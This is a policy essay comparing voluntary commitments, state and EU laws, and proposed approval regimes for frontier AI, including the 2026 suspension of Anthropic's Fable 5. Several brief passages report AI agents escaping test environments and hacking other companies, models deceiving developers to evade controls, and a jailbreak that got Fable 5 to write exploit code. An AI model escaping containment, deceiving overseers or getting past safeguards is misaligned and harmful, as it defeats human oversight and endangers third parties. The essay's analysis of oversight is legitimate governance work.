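Some developers were already sharing models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

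Under these arrangements, a company gives CAISI access to a model, CAISI's staff evaluate it for certain security risks, and the company decides what to do about the results. A company that stopped taking part might break an agreement, but no federal statute requires it to submit its models. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or to the security agencies' advanced cyber expertise. Commerce and the intelligence agencies had argued over who should lead the testing, and the June order gave the NSA the decision on the cyber threshold.

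### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. It does not mean the far more capable AI that some campaigners want to ban. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

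1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

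These are largely agreed practices. The second and fourth layers resemble the internal audit team and board risk committee in the GovAI survey. No developer was publicly known to have either in 2023, so the six companies will be making a real change if they carry out their promises.

An auditor who checks whether controls are working as intended need not ask whether they are strict enough, so a company with modest controls could pass. Sanger writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the third layer, as worded, requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't give the companies a common auditor or a single testing method.

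Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord is not legally enforceable, even for those who signed. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks its reputation and its standing with the White House, but not a fine or a court order.

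The administration met the signatories on 3 December and has since added a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work before they have minimum standards to audit against.

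On 4 October, Trump announced a new Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due by the start of February 2027.

### Compulsion outside the voluntary scheme

The federal government has sometimes intervened without waiting for developers to volunteer. In the spring it stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which Kahn calls "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that model almost as capable as Mythos.

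In June, the government used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everyone. According to Slaughter and May, the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except for organisations outside the US that wanted to use Mythos.

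Supporters of the voluntary approach could cite this as evidence that the state can act in an emergency without a standing law on AI testing. But for a developer, it means officials can cut off its customers on grounds it could not have predicted, while a close rival continues to operate. Under a statute, both companies would at least know in advance what the government may do and why.

### How far supporters go

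Sacks goes furthest, having resisted even the voluntary testing in the May draft. In 2025 he called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the firms they regulate, so he was accusing Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit. He welcomed the Accord, saying that companies were "accepting responsibility" under it. Zuckerberg, who reportedly lobbied against the May draft, also praised the Accord, calling it "a significant positive step".

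Trump accepts voluntary federal testing as long as it doesn't slow developers down much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order, but not all three oppose regulation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Fortune (2026) in a statement that safety frameworks should continue to come from "democratic institutions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify" its controls "into laws or regulations", so a signatory may object to a law only because it would be premature.

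### When a promise becomes expensive

The main objection is that a voluntary practice is least reliable when it matters most. A developer loses little by testing a model that turns out to be safe. But if the test goes badly a week before launch and a rival is about to release a similar model, the company must weigh a sure loss of revenue against a possible harm that would fall mostly on other people. A penalty would change that calculation. The risk to the company's reputation changes it only if outsiders find out about the result, and under the Accord the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board.

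Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". Biden followed the commitments with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan thinks the growth in capabilities since then has made the case for federal action clearer.

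Supporters reply that companies have their own reasons to keep such promises. Trump said of the signatories that "they understand that they have to self-police", and the companies said in the Accord that they were committed to its controls whether or not a law required them. On this view, a developer that fails seriously loses its customers' trust, which could cost it far more than a fine. If the promises fail, Congress can still turn them into law, with better evidence about which controls work.

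The point about customers is convincing for harms that customers would notice and suffer themselves, such as a model leaking their data, but much less convincing for an attack on people who have never dealt with the developer. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, and a biological attack that killed thousands of people would not be. This summer's hacking incidents were small enough, and the federal response to them was another set of voluntary commitments.

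## Write the agreed practices into law

Other policymakers would keep the agreed practices largely as they are and give them legal force. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, in some versions, pay for independent audits, but they would still decide whether to release a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. The European Union started from similar duties and added a power to take a model off the market.

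The first argument for legal requirements is that they would bind every large developer, which addresses a worry raised at GovAI's 2023 workshop that a company may put safety first only if its rivals do. Without a law, a developer can drop a practice whenever it likes. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model, and no British law required it to.

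Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Finally, the state can enforce such a law without much technical knowledge. An official can check whether a company has published its framework without knowing whether the company's newest model could help someone build a weapon, which a licensing body would have to know.

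Industry is divided. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies that lobby for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law may be "moat digging", or making it harder for newcomers to compete. The three states reduce that risk by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

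### Four laws compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute; the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act (2026); the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and the EU's AI Act. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training a model.

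| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
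| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a filing with the state | Same as New York, plus an annual audit | Documentation; for systemic risk, also evaluations, risk reduction and security |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office for filings | Attorney general; the emergency agency for filings | European Commission |
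| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states make a large developer's own framework binding. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without particular safeguards, and then releases one without them, the attorney general can sue. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty without a regulator having to write it. But the company can change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons.

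The state laws have more legal force than the agreed practices, but in some respects they require less. In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The statute doesn't require the developer to hire any, although third-party audits are one of the agreed practices. New York's law requires a little more, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic.

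The penalty clauses also apply only to the large developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report serious incidents too, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't. California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hacking by AI agents that injures nobody, as in the cases of summer 2026, might therefore not be reportable.

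Other provisions go further than most practitioners have endorsed. Through the summaries of risks from internal use, a state learns about models that the public may never see. New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to business registration than to licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. New York's filing provisions do not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day.

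### The ban that New York dropped

New York's original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. It also required an annual audit.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the act no longer contains the ban or the audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53.

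Hochul's complaint has some merit when applied to the ban. A developer cannot tell from the word "unreasonable" how many tests it must run or how much remaining risk a court would tolerate. But courts apply similar standards to doctors and carmakers, and a more specific rule would go out of date sooner. New York dropped the ban in favor of precise paperwork requirements. It let the new office add reporting requirements by regulation, but not limits on what companies may release.

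### The Commission's power over the EU market

The AI Act is the clearest case of a law that began with practices close to the agreed ones and went further. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The duty to mitigate concerns the danger itself, whereas a state attorney general can act only on a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a broken promise. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or they learn that it will.

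The Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They also commission independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It sets and applies the criteria itself, so a cautious company and a reckless one could reach different answers about similar models. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

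Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can open a talk with the provider, who may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

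A provider that refuses the Commission's request at the last stage risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The provider therefore no longer has the final say on whether its model stays on the EU market, although it doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. This takes the law well beyond the agreed practices.

It also gives up one of the main advantages of stopping at those practices, since an official may now have to judge whether a model is too dangerous. Article 93 allows the Commission to act where "necessary and appropriate", which is hardly more specific than the wording Hochul objected to. But the Commission can test the model and talk to the provider before it acts, while a company under the original RAISE Act would have had to predict what a court might later call unreasonable.

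The power has practical limits too. It covers only the EU market, so a company could go on selling the model elsewhere. The Commission would also usually act after release. A recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Three states considered compulsory audits, and only Illinois kept them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped the requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

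Under the Illinois law, the developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises and may limit note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general may also ask for the report, but the Act provides for access "with redactions".

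This audit could catch a company that claims to follow its framework and doesn't, but not one that faithfully follows a weak framework.

SB 315 requires auditors to be competent but creates no body to certify them. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 instead regulate auditors without making audits compulsory. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, who could then use the certificate in their defence if sued over an injury. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct.

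California rewards developers for getting audited, since an audit can help limit their liability, while Illinois threatens to penalize those that don't. A reward avoids forcing every company to buy an audit when there are few good auditors. But the companies least confident of passing have the most reason not to buy one, and those that do may shop around for a lenient auditor. The rules on who may audit matter most for that second problem.

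### Regulating the company, not the model

All these laws use training computation to determine which models they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should base coverage on the company instead. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School.

The first objection is that computation is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it spent more time on a question, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Computation is also hard to count. It is unclear whether work repeated after a failed run restarts from a saved point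 should count twice, or whether the computation used to generate artificial training data should count. Different states could give different answers, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept them under the threshold.

A law could name dangerous capabilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring them under regulation. Some risks also don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a spy who steals a valuable algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and two models that are dangerous only in combination.

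Their sample rule would cover any company that spends over $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They compare it with the regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. A covered company might report at regular intervals on the new capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found. All three state laws require a report when there is a new model, but with regular reports nobody would need to settle whether an updated model counts as new.

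They discuss two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion could build a dangerous model. They admit they have no very good answer for regulating such firms, but they still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

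The state laws already combine the two approaches. They cover only companies that have trained a large model, but revenue determines which of these companies have the heavier duties. Those duties concern a company's procedures as much as its models. Spending may be a better measure than revenue, because a well-funded company with no product yet could train a frontier model and escape most of the state duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. Their approach would work with anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, so it supports a way of writing the law more than it supports stopping at the agreed practices.

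### Bills in Congress

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reports. They have not done so, and the bipartisan bills that Tam describes, on audits, incident reports, evaluations and shutdown, had not become law as of late November 2026. Any that remain unpassed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

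The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is among the toughest proposals. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model, or release it openly, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. As the article describes it, developers would have to take part in the programme but not pass its tests before deploying a model, so the bill stops just short of requiring a licence.

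The more recent *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July, closely follows the wording of California's SB 53 in defining catastrophic risk. However, it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help to build and drops the condition that the help be "expert-level". A shared definition would make it easier to move from state rules to a federal one. All three states have prepared for that move by allowing developers to meet a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, provided that it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

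### Complying and releasing anyway

The central objection to all three state laws is that a developer can obey them fully and still release a model its own staff think is dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should set minimum safety measures and give the public some recourse against companies that release unreasonably risky models. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, cited New York's RAISE Act as the better example, but four months later New York removed the provision the group had praised.

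Suppose a developer's testers conclude that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the managers want to release it anyway. In California, the developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its results no later than the release, though it may redact details for public safety. It may not make a materially misleading statement about the risk. If its framework promises safeguards that the model lacks, the developer is breaking the law. But if the framework makes no such promise, or the developer has just weakened it, the developer can publish the summary and release the model on the same day.

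The testers have some protection. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no rule. New York's amended act has no equivalent. Even after such a report, California's attorney general could not use SB 53 to block the release.

Supporters of disclosure reply that others can act on what a company publishes. A customer can choose a different supplier, a court can use the company's own assessment as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, and legislators can pass a stricter law once they see what companies are willing to release. None of the three laws replaces existing duties of care. A company that publishes a warning and ignores it would have trouble claiming later that it could not have known.

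This reply works better for the reports on new models than for the rest of the system. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised incident totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so a customer will not learn from them which developer had the accident. California's officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, so legislators can learn more than buyers or people who have been harmed.

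Even a full and honest report may come too late, because the developer can publish it when it releases the model. Customers and courts can then respond only after the model is in use.

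## Require approval before release

An approval regime requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, regardless of what it has published about the risks. Many countries already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants this way. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan that moves towards approval for AI, although neither plan would require a licence for every new model from the start.

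### How approval works

A law that requires approval before release must first define which models need it. A computing threshold gives developers a reason to undercount, and a stricter rule gives them a stronger one. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, compared such a threshold to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

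If the model is covered, the developer has to persuade the reviewer that it is safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might claim that its model, as offered on its own website, won't make it much easier for an amateur to build a biological weapon. It could use test results to show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or reports from red teams who tried to get past the safeguards to show that users can't get at that knowledge. Because a safety case spells out the reasoning, the reviewer can look for the weakest step instead of having to work out what a list of test scores proves.

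The stated use matters because an argument that relies on filters running on the developer's servers does not apply if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

Approval also shifts the burden of proof. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an attorney general has to show that a developer broke a rule, whereas under an approval regime the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can't release the model. That could happen often. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a separate category for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, for instance because someone might later make the model more capable by building it into a larger system.

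The reviewer could be a government agency or a private body that the government supervises. Either needs a deadline, and the law has to settle what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overloaded reviewer will let models through unexamined, but if it counts as refusal, developers will have to wait for a decision.

Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted release to no release, with release under extra safeguards in between. The regulator can revoke a developer's licence if the developer stops meeting the safety standards, as financial regulators can revoke a bank's. Developers need a fast way to appeal a refusal, because a model may no longer be at the frontier after a year-long court case.

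### Before training, internal use or release

An advantage of requiring approval before release is that there is a finished model to test. But a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company can profit from a model it never releases, for example by using it to design products and selling only the products. Anderljung and colleagues gave both as reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. The AI agents that hacked other companies in summer 2026 escaped from test environments, which a requirement for approval before release does not cover.

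A gate before internal deployment would come earlier and still give the reviewer a model to examine. It could keep a company from connecting a poorly understood model to its own code and computers. But it is hard to decide when internal deployment begins, since staff and paid testers use early versions long before a model is finished. The law would also have to let the developer run the model to test it, and the agents escaped during testing. None of the three main designs includes a separate gate at this point.

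Before training, a reviewer can judge only the plan and the company. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require good protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cite similar rules in other fields. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before testing, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Such a licence shows that a company is fit to do risky work, but not that the resulting model will be safe.

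### Who could block a model

The 2023 paper's design is the closest of the three to a true licence. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop it. The government could block the model by refusing one, although Anderljung and colleagues did not choose an agency to issue licences. They offered licensing as one option, suitable only for the riskiest activities and only if other approaches appeared inadequate. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper has 24 authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them necessarily endorse every claim.

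Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that it is time for stronger rules. He had favoured transparency laws while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he says Mythos has since shown that the danger is real. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model's risks were unacceptable, the government could "block or deter" its deployment.

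The detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, its *Advanced AI Framework*, is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer publishes a report on a new model when it releases it, and an independent evaluator reviews the developer's wider risk report, which comes out at least every six months. The developer does not have to wait for anyone's permission, and a model could be in use before an outsider has assessed it. In the main version of the plan, a government agency could act only after one of four violations:

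1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Developers could challenge remedies through a fast-track court review.

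Like a safety case, the six-monthly risk report must explain why the remaining risk is or isn't acceptable, in enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning. But the burden of proof stays largely with the government. The agency has to identify a violation, and it depends on what the developer or evaluator has already found to judge the danger, which is the central question.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier, and developers would voluntarily share those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective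 and robust", a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body with the power to screen the most advanced models. But at first it would screen only what companies chose to share, and a developer could release a model that had done badly in the tests. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or who would enforce them. FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law, so the proposed body would probably need an act of Congress before it could block a model's release.

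| | Anderljung and colleagues' licence | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's voluntary stage | Hassabis's compulsory stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that could be severely dangerous | Those of developers that train with over 10²⁵ operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Those that reach set benchmark scores | Same |
| Must the developer wait for permission? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
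| Who could block a model? | A government agency, not named | A government agency, or a court at its request | Only the developer | Not specified |
| Grounds for blocking | Failure to show compliance with safety standards | One of four violations | None | Failing the tests |

Hassabis's softer plan drew wider support. According to TechCentral, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day, though xAI's Elon Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Government was less supportive. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House AI adviser until the end of June, had said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most far-reaching state bills had failed by June 2026, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

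### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the US government showed that it could stop a model without an approval regime. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the US and all foreign persons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone.

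The letter used an "is informed" requirement, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was a doubtful use of the power. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

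Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. Giving a foreigner in the US access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology itself. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that foreign developers can use Fable's answers to train a rival model, which is known as distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that unconvincing, because the rules also exempt machine-readable software, even though people can laboriously reverse-engineer it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

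Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and says that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its claim is specific, and outsiders with access to the models could check it.

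The government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organisations and, as Tech Policy Press notes, to their foreign employees. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed an export licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to discuss with officials which other partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

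In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new automatic filter. It says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

The result looks much like conditional approval. Officials withheld permission, the developer changed its product, and officials let it return. But they published no criteria or deadline. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the episode as evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed. Close American allies lost access while they were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems.

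Under the strictest limits in Anthropic's plan, an agency probably could not have suspended Fable 5 on the evidence the company describes. The agency could not have relied on its own view of the danger, and Anthropic says outside testers had found Fable's safeguards much stronger than those of earlier models. The plan would have spared Anthropic's customers a pointless shutdown if the jailbreak was as minor as the company believes, but the agency would have had to wait for an evaluator to agree even if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared.

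Under Hassabis's plan, the body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before release and worked with Anthropic to fix the flaw afterwards. TechCentral points out that the government would still have had its export-control powers. The government would also keep them under Anthropic's plan as written. An approval regime would prevent a repeat only if Congress also restricted those powers.

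### Capture and entrenchment

Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture because it depends on the companies to explain the technology. The companies can then steer the rules without bribing or deceiving anyone. An approval body is an especially attractive target because its decisions matter far more to a developer than a change in reporting duties.

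Hassabis's plan is more vulnerable to industry influence than the other 2026 proposal because the companies would fund the body that judges them and would at first help develop its tests. TechCentral cites a warning from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while giving governments cover. Hassabis replies that only substantial funding can attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. He would put independent experts on the board and have the body write secret tests of its own once it can.

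The weak point in Anthropic's plan is that a developer could choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, with a common fund paying for their work. Anderljung and colleagues would also make officials wait before working for companies they regulated, and would involve a wide range of interest groups in writing the rules. These remedies are all plausible, but the proposals make most of them optional, and a captured legislature could leave them out.

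Government may also misuse the process, by approving a friendly company's model quickly and finding problems with a critic's. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the government issued the Fable order. That doesn't prove the order was a punishment, but it would make companies nervous. One optional safeguard in Anthropic's plan would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

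Even an honest regulator can entrench the leading companies, because a large firm can afford a safety case more easily than a small one. Both 2026 plans try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's sets thresholds for revenue and spending, and Hassabis's covers only models that reach the frontier. But once a newcomer is good enough to threaten the leaders, it has to meet the same requirements as they do, with less money and experience. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

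Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission aimed his "moat digging" warning at companies that want regulation together with exemptions from competition law. The warning applies most directly to the part of Hassabis's plan in which the body would coordinate a slowdown among developers, because rivals that agree to hold back their products would probably need such an exemption. It is a weaker objection to an independent agency that checks each company separately.

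If a company would benefit from a rule, the rule's details deserve a close look, but the rule may still be a good one. Anthropic's plan would subject Anthropic itself to fines that rise with its global revenue. That is hard to explain as self-protection alone, although the company may expect its competitors to find compliance harder.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the best argument for checking a model before release, because even the European Commission's power to recall a model can't remove the copies people already have. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers should perhaps not publish the weights of potentially dangerous frontier models until there is a safe way to do so. They mention LLaMA, which Meta released only to approved researchers in February 2023, but which was on several public websites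 within a week.

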